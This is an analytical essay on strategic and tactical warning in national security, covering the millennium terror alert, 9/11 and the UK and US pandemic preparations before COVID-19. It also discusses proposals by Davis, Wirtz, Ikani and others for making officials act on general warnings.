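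Copple thinks the vocabulary of intelligence encourages this mistake. Analysts attach high, moderate or low confidence to their judgments, and people associate high confidence with unambiguous warning. But readers outside the agencies often don't understand the difference between moderate and high confidence, and some mistake high confidence for certainty. Copple wants plans that can start on ambiguous warning, based on an adversary's posture and readiness to begin a war. She considers the military's newer terms, "warning of war" and "warning of attack," an improvement, but thinks they still allow wishful thinking.

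An essay on strategic warning released by the CIA supports her view and claims more broadly that nearly all nations have been able to achieve tactical surprise except in unusual circumstances. It adds that after a surprise, officials tend to demand faster collection and reporting and overlook the possibility that analysts could have judged an attack probable much earlier, without a last-minute breakthrough.

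Copple writes that for every case like Ukraine there have been dozens like Pearl Harbor. She has not counted them, and the true ratio is probably less discouraging, because agencies keep many of their successes secret. But her advice does not depend on the exact ratio, because a plan that works only with precise warning is dangerous when the possible loss is very large, even if the warning fails to come only occasionally.

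*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats a related choice as a formal decision problem. An analyst who has seen some signs of an attack can warn the official she advises now or wait until she knows more. Suppose he acts on only one general warning in five, but an early warning leaves time for measures that would cut the loss by 60%. Warning him now reduces the expected loss by 12%. If she waits and learns the details in time, he will act nine times in ten and prevent 95% of the loss when he does, which reduces the expected loss by about 86%.

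Waiting is better in this example only if she has more than about a 14% chance of learning the particulars in time. She could also send a general warning now and a specific one later, which would be better still unless the first left officials with too little trust in her to act on the second. Dahl's evidence and Copple's advice are compatible because a specific warning can be several times as effective as a general one and still not be worth waiting for.

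Copple's approach would make some harms of false alarms worse, because governments would act more often on ambiguous signs. It makes most sense for measures like Nimitz's, which are minor compared with the possible loss and easy to reverse. It is harder to justify for a full mobilization, which is expensive and may frighten the other side into attacking.

The strongest claim for general preparation, reported by Davis, is that a prepared government may limit the damage from a surprise attack better than an unprepared government that had notice. Nobody has tested this systematically, and it depends on preparing for the right kind of attack. Israel had built a formidable barrier around Gaza, and Hamas broke through it. But Pearl Harbor shows why the argument is plausible. When radar on Oahu picked up the incoming planes, the army in Hawaii was mainly worried about sabotage. A garrison expecting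 an air raid could have used the hour before the attack to get its fighters into the air. With crews already at the anti-aircraft guns, it would have been better able to defend itself even without the radar sighting.

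## What happened to general warnings about a pandemic?

In the cases so far, the danger came from an enemy who could hide or change his plans. Pandemics involve no enemy, and they recur often enough for officials to estimate how likely one is. If secrecy and doubts about an enemy's intentions were the main reasons officials neglect general warnings, governments should have done better with COVID-19.

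Britain is the best-documented case, because a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence has studied it. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." Britain had also failed to finish many of its preparations.

### The long-range warnings

The British government ranks possible emergencies in a classified risk assessment, and in 2008 it began publishing a shorter version, the National Risk Register. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant risk of these emergencies from 2005 until just before COVID-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing gave the chance of an influenza pandemic as 3% a year, based on three in the 20th century, and the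 number of deaths in a "reasonable worst case" as 750,000.

This was a strategic warning, with no date or particular strain of virus. But it included a probability and a number of deaths, and the August 2001 brief on Bin Ladin had neither. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in five years is about 14%.

Officials also tested their plans in exercises. The first important one, Exercise Shipshape, was held in June 2003, following the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The exercise pointed to the need for contact tracing, quarantine, health checks at the border, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a national response plan.

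Exercise Alice, in February 2016, concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including developing a diagnostic test with a plan to increase capacity, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. Nobody was assigned to carry them out. The health department's most senior civil servant later testified that the department had partially carried out some of them, but it never completed the paper on South Korea.

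In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, more than 950 people spent three days working through the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that had caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organizers drew 22 detailed lessons, many of them about the lack of spare capacity in hospitals, social care and mortuary services. They concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic."

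Ministers did respond to Cygnus. In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council agreed that the government should consider encouraging people without essential jobs to stay at home. It also wanted plans for pandemics with different characteristics, and work on more radical ways to control transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board started the next month, but its work plan left out all three.

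The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Hancock testified that he had found the board reassuring, because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen." But in August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies had written that the program lacked resources.

Another reassurance was probably false. In risk assessments from 2008 to 2019, officials repeatedly wrote that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, did not receive one and is not satisfied that it ever existed. Readers of the assessments could have checked this claim with a simple request, as could readers of the August 2001 brief with its claim about 70 FBI investigations.

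American officials received similar warnings. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, warned about a worldwide pandemic in his annual threat assessment. Later that year the Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion. A contributor to The Hill wrote that the exercise "virtually laid out" what happened a few months later.

### Preparing for the wrong disease

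If the readiness board had met every month and completed its plan, Britain would have been better prepared for influenza but would still have lacked much of what it needed in 2020.

The general warning was about infectious disease as a whole, so planners had to choose which diseases to prepare for. They used only two scenarios, pandemic influenza and an emerging infectious disease, and the health department modeled the second on SARS alone. Hallett's report includes the figures for both scenarios and for past epidemics.

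| | Influenza scenario, 2019 | Emerging-disease scenario, 2019 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 820,000 | 200 | More than 225,000 by June 2023 |
| UK cases | 32.8 million | 2,000 | More than 90% of people, over time |
| Infection without symptoms | Widespread in past pandemics | Not widespread in SARS | Widespread |
| Planned or actual response | Cope with the consequences | Trace contacts and end the outbreak | Lockdowns, with mass testing built from scratch |

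COVID-19 fell between the two scenarios. Planners had imagined an even deadlier pandemic, but did not expect to stop it. The government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, described containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible. Local planners were to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Planners did expect to stop the disease in the SARS-like scenario, but that scenario involved only a few thousand cases. Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracing, regarded a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease as "large scale."

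Spread by people without symptoms made this gap much more serious. In the Public Health England paper *Are asymptomatic people with COVID-19 infectious?*, Singanayagam and Zambon (2020) explain that the success of measures taken in reaction to cases depends partly on how many infections come from people without symptoms and partly on how many others each infected person infects.

Suppose each infected person infects three others. If people pass the virus on only when they are ill, isolating them as soon as they have symptoms can end the outbreak. But if 40% of infections come from people without symptoms, each case still causes 1.2 more even when every sick person is isolated, and the outbreak grows. Health workers then have to find and quarantine people who feel well, which requires a lot of testing and tracing.

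*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue against planning for a few chosen scenarios. It says that influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the response to COVID-19 was ineffective because the preparations had not anticipated asymptomatic transmission. This is broadly right, but it puts too much of the blame on the choice of influenza. Hallett's table of past epidemics lists asymptomatic infection as widespread in every influenza pandemic from 1918 to 2009. Ikani notes that people without symptoms may transmit influenza less often than COVID-19, but influenza planners still had no reason to assume that all carriers would look ill. SARS was the misleading precedent on this point. The influenza strategy had a different fault, in that planners gave up on containment from the start.

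Hancock told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said he "half" agreed. The government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, had also told the prime minister in October 2013 that officials did not consistently use the risk assessment to guide prevention. He raised the problem twice more in 2014.

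Some witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan," an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The Inquiry rejected this, because SARS and MERS had shown that a coronavirus could cause a serious epidemic. In 2018 the World Health Organization had also added "Disease X," an unknown future pathogen, to its list of research priorities. In 2013 an expert committee advising the health department on emerging diseases said that a new outbreak was likely but that it could not estimate the impact, and the department still planned for 200 deaths.

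The best defense of the planners is that they could not prepare for everything. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, testified that her office lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Influenza was also a sensible first choice, and experts still consider it the greatest pandemic risk. But a system for testing and tracing large numbers of people would have been useful against several diseases. Planners would have seen that Britain lacked such a system if they had worked through just one more scenario, a SARS-like virus that spread widely.

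A more specific warning can therefore do harm. "Pandemic influenza" is more specific than "a pandemic of some respiratory virus," and the extra detail was wrong for the pandemic that came. Officials who had worked on the influenza warning could also believe they had dealt with pandemics in general, as the health department's slogan, "ready for flu, ready for anything," suggested.

### January to March 2020

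The first official reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, came at the end of December 2019. British officials had a briefing on it by January 7, according to the Inquiry's document list for Public Health England's *Are asymptomatic people with 2019nCov infectious?* (2020). On January 10, Chinese scientists released the genome of a new coronavirus, according to the official history in *Understanding the pathogen*.

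By the end of January, there was also evidence that people without symptoms might spread the virus. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reports that on January 28 the government's emergency scientific committee, SAGE, noted "limited evidence" of such transmission. The same day, Whitty took Hancock aside to tell him about "credible evidence" of it from Germany.

Hallett has called February 2020 a "lost month." According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the Cabinet did not meet during the school holiday that month, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the emergency committee, Cobra. In remarks reported by the news station KION, Hallett said the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that up to 80% of people would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case.

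The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives several reasons for the delay. Britain had little testing capacity, so ministers did not know how far the virus had spread. The health department gave them misleading assurances, and many people believed the country was well prepared. The unfinished response to the earlier warnings thus made the new ones seem less urgent.

By March 13 it was clear that the UK had several times as many cases as officials had estimated, and that merely slowing the virus might leave hospitals overwhelmed. Johnson's advisers worked out a new strategy in Downing Street that weekend, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The government advised people to keep their distance from others on March 16 and ordered them to stay at home on March 23. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the lockdown should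 have come a week earlier. According to its modeling, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1. The Inquiry also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

The United States lost time as well. Dahl's *Lessons from COVID-19*, published by Just Security, reports that on January 23 an intelligence briefer told President Donald Trump that "the good news was the virus did not appear that deadly." The article also cites a Senate committee's finding that surveillance by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) missed at least half of the cases that entered the country in January and February. The public therefore received false assurances that the virus was not spreading in the United States. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020), Dahl mentions the charge that Trump knew by early February how serious the threat was and declined to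 take decisive action.

Commentators disagree about whether officials had tactical warning in these weeks. The contributor to The Hill thinks the United States wasted at least two months of it, and contrasts this with the summer of 2001, when the warnings were probably too imprecise to justify the cost of countermeasures. Dahl thinks tactical intelligence about the virus was "too little, too late."

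They disagree partly because the term fits diseases badly. A terrorist plot has a target and a date before anyone is hurt, and a spy can discover them. A new pandemic virus usually involves no plan, so most of the details appear only after people start falling ill. By Grabo's definition, which depends on the time left to respond, any tactical warning of a pandemic comes when the outbreak has already begun.

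By the end of January, officials in both countries could know what the virus was, where it had started and that people without symptoms might spread it. They did not know how many people it would kill or how many cases their countries already had. The available information was probably too little to justify closing schools and businesses, but it was enough to justify starting to buy protective equipment and expand laboratories, which would have cost little compared with the possible loss.

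### Ikani's scoring of the British case

Ikani rates analysis, communication (which she calls "process") and political reception separately, which suits the British record because that record is hard to call simply a failure of intelligence or a failure to act. She gives each one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. She applied the scheme to COVID-19 in Britain using eight public records, including testimony the Inquiry heard before publishing its conclusions.

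She grades analysis as a significant failure. Experts had recognized the danger of a pandemic, which gave some useful warning, but analysts relied too heavily on influenza. In the 2018 security risk assessment, they rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of new infectious diseases at only three.

Ikani gives communication the lowest grade, complete failure. She found that scientists did not give advice in a structured way and that departments had no protocols for sharing information, although better sharing was one of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. She also blames groupthink about letting the virus spread in a controlled way until enough people were immune.

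Ikani also rates political reception as a significant failure. Ministers underestimated the virus, worried about the economy and about how the public would react to restrictions, and repeatedly changed direction. She does not call it a complete failure because they did eventually act.

The grade of complete failure for communication looks too harsh, and significant failure would fit the evidence better. On her scale, complete failure means that warnings did not reach decisionmakers in time and in a form that let them act. But Whitty told Hancock about silent spread on the day that SAGE discussed it, and all four governments knew the worst-case figure. Groupthink about controlled spread also seems to belong under analysis or political reception, because it concerns what people believed rather than whether a message reached them.

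Her scores also combine the years of planning with the first months of 2020. Separate scores would be more informative, because during the planning years analysts judged the scale of a possible pandemic well and its type badly, while in early 2020 they identified the virus quickly but could not tell how far it had spread.

Ikani's other two cases have quite different patterns. Before the 2016 US election, intelligence agencies identified Russian hacking of the Democratic National Committee (full success), but slow and clumsy communication delayed the warning by about a year (significant failure). The Obama administration was receptive to the warning but struggled to choose a response (moderate success/failure). Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, European Union staff gave partial warnings (moderate success/failure), which reached the right forums (near success). When the Polish and Swedish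 ministers repeated the warnings there, many officials dismissed the ministers as biased against Russia (significant failure).

In *Heed the warning*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Ikani (2026) applied the same approach to the fall of Kabul in 2021, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the coup in Niger in 2023. She again found that some parts of the warning process worked while others failed. But she concluded that the decisive problem in all three cases was NATO's failure to turn its members' differing views into an agreed basis for action. This adds to her earlier scheme, which gives political reception a single grade. The warning about Ukraine that she had called a success in Washington still fell short in NATO as a whole. Her remedies include exercises in which members practice dealing with such disagreements.

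### Dahl's explanation

In Just Security, Dahl applies his theory about precise intelligence and receptive officials to COVID-19. He cites Coats's 2019 assessment as a strategic warning that was not enough. The assessment also covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, competition between great powers and environmental change, and Dahl asks where policymakers would have started even if they had wanted to address all these dangers.

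He then argues that the agencies failed to provide the specific warning needed once the outbreak began. US intelligence did little more than repeat public information, some of it misleading. No government agency was prepared to combine all the available data, so Johns Hopkins University created the dashboard that tracked the disease. Canada had a surveillance network designed for this kind of crisis, but it failed as well. Too many leaders, including Trump, were unwilling to act on the warnings they did receive.

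The British case gives this explanation some support. Years of exercises did not produce a national system for mass testing, but ministers changed their strategy within days of learning how many cases there were and what was likely to happen to the hospitals. Ministers' receptivity also mattered, because evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus reached Hancock in January and the government still wasted February.

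However, Dahl's two conditions leave out whether officials had the means to respond. Even if, on January 28, Hancock had believed everything Whitty told him and had known the exact number of cases in the country, he could not have ordered mass testing and tracing, because nobody had built the laboratories or trained the staff. That work takes months or years, so officials would have had to begin it earlier, in response to a strategic warning or a previous outbreak.

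After its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea built up hospital capacity for isolating patients and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the country was able to detect COVID-19 cases in January 2020 and quickly isolate people who might be contagious. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS.

Both had learned from outbreaks at home, which probably made their officials more receptive, as Dahl would expect. They also differed from Britain in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the earlier preparation helped. But Exercise Alice gave British officials a chance to learn from South Korea four years before COVID-19, and they never finished the briefing paper.

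## What has made officials act on a general warning?

Officials often start to listen only after a disaster. South Korea and Taiwan improved their defenses against new viruses after outbreaks at home, and Nimitz prepared for Midway six months after Pearl Harbor. In December 1999, however, the US government mobilized against terrorism at home without a new attack to prompt it. The 9/11 Commission described those weeks as the one period when the whole government seemed to be working together on the problem.

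### The millennium alert

On November 30, 1999, Jordanian intelligence intercepted a phone call from Abu Zubaydah, Bin Ladin's longtime ally, to a Palestinian extremist named Khadr Abu Hoshar. "The time for training is over," Abu Zubaydah said. Jordanian police suspected this was a signal to attack, so they arrested Abu Hoshar and 15 others and informed Washington. According to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004), the group planned to begin by attacking a hotel in Amman, the border crossings into Israel and two Christian holy sites when tourists would crowd them. Searchers found detonators and 71 drums of acids. One of the plotters was born in California and had driven a cab in Boston.

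The CIA told the White House that this was probably one of a series of attacks planned for the millennium. On December 8 the principals, the cabinet-level officials responsible for national security, told Clarke's Counterterrorism Security Group to plan how to disrupt the others. Most of the early response was abroad. Tenet spoke to 20 foreign counterparts, and the CIA and its partners pursued suspects in eight countries. In the United States, the FBI put its field offices on alert, but national security adviser Samuel Berger saw no need to alarm the public.

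On December 14 Ahmed Ressam took a rental car on the ferry from Victoria, Canada, to Port Angeles, Washington. He let every other car leave first, wrongly assuming the last one would attract less attention. Customs officers noticed that he was nervous and sent him for a second inspection. He offered a Costco membership card as identification and tried to run when an officer began to pat him down. Officers found powder and liquid in the spare tire well and took them for drugs until one officer pried open a black box and found a timing device. Investigators guessed that his target was in Seattle, but later learned that it was Los Angeles airport.

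The inspector who referred Ressam for the second search credited her training and experience. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the national alert seemed to have played no role in his arrest.

However, the arrest greatly expanded the alert. The FBI asked for an unprecedented number of special wiretaps, and Clarke's group met every day. FBI officials, who normally told the White House little about their investigations, briefed the principals in person. Local police departments and airport managers received a kind of threat information they had not seen before. Network news covered the arrest for a week, and worried callers swamped the FBI's field offices.

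### Leads, a date and publicity

Everyone had known the date of the millennium for years. The public was already anxious about Y2K, the computer failures that many people expected when the year changed to 2000, and some officials had worried that terrorists might exploit those failures. But the mobilization against terrorism began only after the arrests in Jordan, and it became intense in the United States only after an arrest there. This order suggests that the date was not enough and that tactical leads started the response, as Dahl would expect.

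Those leads concerned plots that the police had already stopped. The day after Ressam's arrest, Berger told President Clinton that the FBI would urge police forces to do more, but he stressed that the government had no specific information about planned attacks. So for the rest of the month officials acted mainly on a general warning. They knew from the arrests that the danger was real and had reached the United States. In the summer of 2001 officials had many reports but no comparable arrest until Moussaoui's in August. Tenet heard about that arrest but did not mention it to the White House.

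The date probably also helped because officials knew roughly how long they would have to keep up the effort. An agency can cancel leave for three weeks but not indefinitely. Even this short alert strained the CIA. Its managers reckoned that the alert had used up the Counterterrorist Center's funds for the fiscal year, and the Bin Ladin unit had spent 140% of its allocation. The unit's head told the 9/11 Commission that his overworked staff had perhaps let down afterward. In January 2000, the CIA lost the trail of Mihdhar and Hazmi in Bangkok.

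Publicity spread the alert beyond Washington. In *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the 9/11 Commission treats shared information as at least as important as Y2K in explaining why officials acted, because people across the country knew that the police had caught an actual terrorist. Reporters were also asking the Justice Department, the FAA and major airports what they were doing, which may have put pressure on officials. But the arrests caused most of the coverage, so we cannot tell from this case what publicity would have achieved without them.

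The alert is much better evidence that officials can mobilize than that their mobilizing prevented an attack. The CIA's leaders later heard that the operations abroad had disrupted some plots. But on January 3, 2000, al-Qaeda operatives tried to bomb the destroyer USS *The Sullivans* in Aden and failed only because their boat, overloaded with explosives, sank. They salvaged the explosives, and nobody in Washington learned of the attempt at the time.

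The alert also produced few lasting precautions. The urgency sustained wiretaps and daily meetings but did not last through a budget cycle. One of Clarke's staff noted that only a "chance discovery" had prevented a possible attack, and in March 2000 the principals agreed to give the CIA more money, crack down on terrorist organizations in the United States and tighten immigration enforcement. The FBI expanded its joint terrorism task forces. Proposals for the border included tighter controls on student visas and round-the-clock staffing of land crossings. These proposals depended on underfunded agencies and on congressional committees that paid more attention to interest groups than to the White House, and the changes were only beginning by September 2001.

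### A warning that met a decision already due

During the Cold War, estimates of Soviet nuclear forces informed a decision that officials had to make every year. The Pentagon had to request some number of missiles and bombers, and Congress had to vote on the request. Davis writes that the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon closely tied their work on the Soviet nuclear threat to the annual schedule for planning weapons purchases and to the congressional budget calendar.

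Most strategic warnings require more than this, because the official must first agree to take up a new problem. Suppose the energy minister in the invented country learns about the threat to substations a month after her budget closes. She could forget about it in the eleven months before the next budget closes. If she learns about it while her staff is drafting the budget, she has to decide whether to include the spare transformers, and a colleague can ask her to explain her decision.

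Davis describes the Cold War arrangement as one extreme that the urgency of the threat made possible. It also had powerful supporters in the armed services, which wanted the weapons that a worrying estimate would justify. Hospitals that need spare beds for a pandemic rarely have such powerful supporters.

A well-timed warning can still be wrong. James Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), a history of reforms to intelligence analysis, lists the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" among the controversies that damaged confidence in American intelligence. In both cases, fears of a Soviet lead proved exaggerated. Linking warnings closely to the budget helps officials buy the right weapons when the warnings are accurate, but it can also lead them to buy too many when the threat is exaggerated.

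Officials have sometimes acted without such a link. Davis credits strategic warning with helping the United States defuse Indian and Pakistani preparations for war in the early 1990s. The information was not conclusive, but it was strong enough to convince experienced analysts. He thinks officials usually respond when a warning has a favorable balance of evidence to inference. Diplomacy was also easier than new weapons or border controls because officials could begin it without waiting for a new budget.

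### Preparing the official before the warning

Davis wanted to create something like the Cold War link for other threats. Several of his nine recommendations are about the analysts' own work and include more staff, better training and more attention to dangers that seem unlikely. Others would involve policymakers long before there is anything to warn them about.

Davis suggests asking officials which developments worry them most, and giving the most damaging dangers priority over the most likely ones. At first, officials would largely choose the topics. As officials came to trust the process, analysts could propose more topics, though officials would still confirm the choice. Davis still wants analysts to raise dangers that officials have overlooked, and he wants officials to be more willing to listen when they do.

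Officials would also help choose the indicators, so they would not need a long explanation when one changed. Davis gives the example of a friendly government that analysts consider safe as long as its army stays loyal. Public anger about the economy may matter more than the analysts think, or junior officers may share that anger and refuse to put down a protest. Analysts could then watch informal newsletters, church sermons, and the price and quality of rice, which affects the mood of officers' families as well as everyone else's.

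The warning should also help the official decide what to do. In what Davis calls "action analysis," analysts identify possible measures and compare their costs and benefits, and policymakers recommend and choose among them. He says senior analysts already do this in meetings and phone calls. They are more reluctant to do it in writing, probably because they are unsure how policy decisions work and whether it is ethical for them to get involved.

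Officials can also use costs and benefits to set the trigger for each measure. In the invented country, spare transformers and repair crews cost $500 million a year and would save $40 billion if saboteurs struck, so they are worth paying for once the chance of an attack exceeds 1.25% a year. Guards at all 1,000 substations would save the same amount but cost $10 billion a year, so they are worthwhile only above 25%. Ministers could debate the costs and agree on both thresholds in advance, when nobody is under pressure. They could also agree on which signs, such as a series of break-ins, would justify raising the estimated chance of an attack.

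In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish institute, James Wirtz proposes four steps for connecting warning with response. They overlap with Davis's reforms but put more emphasis on how plans depend on warning:

1. *Fit the strategy to the intelligence.* A plan that needs weeks of notice will fail if analysts can give only hours. Israel's plan in 1973 failed in much the same way.
2. *Agree on who will act.* Officials and analysts should settle who receives a warning, who will recognize it and who will respond. Before Pearl Harbor, Wirtz writes, officials in Washington and Oahu all seemed to think that someone else understood the situation and would deal with it.
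3. *Build trust.* Intelligence managers should explain what their agencies can and cannot do, and officials should explain what they are trying to achieve.
4. *Expect a general assessment.* Analysts can rarely predict a specific event. They are more likely to report that an opponent is moving from its routine peacetime posture to one in which it could attack.

Wirtz's second step requires somebody to be responsible for the response as well as the warning. The 9/11 Commission proposed a National Counterterrorism Center that would combine intelligence and plan operations for the whole executive branch. Gordon Lederman, in a chapter for the Hoover Press, calls this approach virtually unprecedented. Congress created the center in 2004. Such an office can notice when the FBI and the CIA are each waiting for the other to act, but it still needs the authority to make them act.

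### Working through an attack in advance

The 9/11 Commission found that Cold War specialists had developed many methods for avoiding surprise, and that nearly all of them had the same four steps. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, then choose indicators of the most dangerous possible attacks. Agencies collect intelligence on those indicators. The government then adopts defenses against those attacks, or at least arranges to get earlier warning of them. The Commission applied these steps to the use of aircraft as weapons.

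| Step | Applied to aircraft | Before September 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine the attack | Plan it from al-Qaeda's side and look for what the group lacks | The Counterterrorist Center did no such analysis |
| Choose indicators | Suspected terrorists training to fly large jets, or trying to buy advanced simulators | The center chose none |
| Collect intelligence | Require agencies to look for these signs and report them | No agency had such a requirement |
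| Adopt defenses | Harden cockpit doors, search flagged passengers, retrain crews | The FAA reacted to specific threats and did not study the whole system |

The Commission believes that an analyst who imagined planning the attack as al-Qaeda would have to plan it would soon have noticed that the group had no known suicide operative able to fly a large jet. Knives and airline tickets are easy to buy, but learning to fly takes months and involves instructors who may become suspicious. The analyst would therefore have had reason to look at flight schools. If the government had been watching them for signs of an attack, the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest might have looked like evidence of a plot it was already worried about.

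Officials had already considered that terrorists might use a plane as a weapon. In 1995 an accomplice in a plot against airliners told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and there was no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution. Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command considered a drill in which a hijacked airliner would crash into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for a war in Korea.

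Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings or more. The Commission's example is easier to follow because readers know which theory was right. The four steps do not specify how many other theories analysts should develop. Davis's preference for the most damaging dangers would have helped to shorten the list, but it would still have included attacks with truck bombs or germs.

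The choice of indicator also matters. A rule to report every foreign student at a flight school would have produced many false alarms, but a rule to report beginners who paid to train on a Boeing 747 simulator would have produced far fewer and still included Moussaoui. Some of the defenses required no indicator, since a stronger cockpit door resists both ordinary and suicidal hijackers.

Analysts did regularly apply these methods to al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which the Commission calls an important exception, so they evidently knew how to use them. They did not apply them to attacks using aircraft, partly because nobody in the government had the job of studying the country's own vulnerabilities in this way.

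### The reform of 1992

Nine years before the attacks, Robert Gates, the director of central intelligence, had tried to solve part of this problem by asking a task force whether the government's warning system still made sense after the Cold War. The DCI Task Force's *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), which drew on 47 expert witnesses, reported that no earlier bureaucratic solution had worked for long. Responsibility was spread so widely that nobody really answered for the system. The task force wanted one senior official to be accountable for warning, and small warning groups in the major agencies to work alongside the ordinary analysts.

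Gates adopted much of this advice in July. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning* (1992), a memorandum to the agencies, set out what would happen after an analyst raised an alarm. The report would go to the agency heads, perhaps within an hour or two, and each agency would have to reply in writing by a deadline. Gates would then decide whether to send it to policymakers and whether to order a national estimate. Either step would trigger more intelligence collection on the subject. A senior official would review how the system was working every six months. Gates wanted to screen out false alarms but also to make sure that nobody could simply dismiss a warning.

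The agreed actions were detailed, but nearly all of them were for intelligence agencies to take. Policymakers did not have to reply or order any precautions. Gates also limited the system to events no more than six months away, which excluded most dangers that require new equipment or laws to address. He left office the following January, and the 9/11 Commission heard that the measures languished under his successors.

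### How the remedies can fail

Involving policymakers gives them more opportunities to distort the analysis. An official who dislikes a conclusion could keep the topic off the list or choose indicators that are unlikely to change. Davis acknowledges this danger and cites the disputes over Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s. He says the leaders of both sides should not tolerate any abuse, but this would do little good if those leaders were applying the pressure.

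A 1996 commission on the intelligence agencies gives his view better support. It judged that officials ignored the work of analysts who were too distant from them more often than they corrupted the work of analysts who were too close. The DCI Task Force also suggested that its senior warning official could add a personal assessment whenever the agencies' joint product seemed incomplete or misleading. Such an assessment does not stop officials from choosing convenient indicators, but it makes the choice harder to hide.

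Triggers also have weaknesses. A minister who does not want to pay for transformers could set a prudent-sounding trigger, such as a 10% chance of an attack each year. If the chance were 5%, she would give up a net saving of $1.5 billion a year by waiting. She could also dispute the estimate each time it approached 10%. An observable trigger, such as three break-ins in a month, is harder to dispute, but an enemy who learns of it can stop at two. Analysts may also choose the wrong sign, as Zeira did in 1973 when he watched Egypt's airfields while its army prepared to cross the canal.

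These problems are reasons to use several indicators and review them often. They are weaker reasons to do without triggers, because an official with no agreed trigger can also wait too long, and her colleagues will find it harder to show that she did.

### A separate warning unit or ordinary analysts?

John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), argue for a small unit of senior analysts whose only job is to warn. Both men worked in US intelligence and taught warning at the National Intelligence University. According to Jason Manosevitz's review for The Cipher Brief, *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, they reject the doctrine that every analyst is a warning analyst. They think ordinary analysts cannot do the work and that their managers will not support it. They would also let the unit bypass the usual process in which agencies agree on a text, because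 that process can remove an unpopular judgment before any policymaker reads it.

Davis would give most of the warning work to ordinary units, which already have the databases, expertise and contacts with policymakers. He would rather train more analysts in warning than make the organization more complicated. But he recognizes that daily questions from officials tend to crowd out longer research, and that analysts who warn may have to contradict their colleagues. He therefore keeps a role for specialized offices, which could issue independent warnings and give analysts a temporary place to work away from their own units.

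The DCI Task Force offers some support for using specialists. It found that they used much the same reasoning and evidence as other analysts but were more likely to identify threats because they were looking for them. Looking for threats is useful when everyone else assumes that little will change, but it may also produce more false alarms. Manosevitz also criticizes Gentry and Gordon for not explaining how their unit would avoid groupthink or selecting evidence to suit its conclusions.

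Neither arrangement guarantees that officials will listen. In October 1990 a US intelligence estimate accurately warned that Yugoslavia was close to collapse. Gentry and Gordon write that senior policymakers ignored it because the message was unwelcome. Manosevitz thinks warnings should reach mid-level officials as well as the president and cabinet, because mid-level officials often bring decisions to their superiors. An ordinary analyst who regularly meets these officials has an advantage over a warning specialist they do not know.

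Separate units are also easy to close. Gentry and Gordon regret the loss of the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, the post that Gates had tried to strengthen. In August 2025 ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced that it was closing its long-range forecasting unit, the Strategic Futures Group. The closure was part of a reorganization that would cut ODNI's staff from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). The group's main task was to write a report on global trends every four years. More officials would have had a reason to defend a unit that contributed to decisions every month.

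The task force's proposed mixed arrangement seems the most sensible. Ordinary analysts would keep in touch with policymakers, and a few specialists would be free to disagree with them. Davis's position is similar. But the choice rests on experience and argument, because nobody has compared how often officials act on warnings from each kind of unit.

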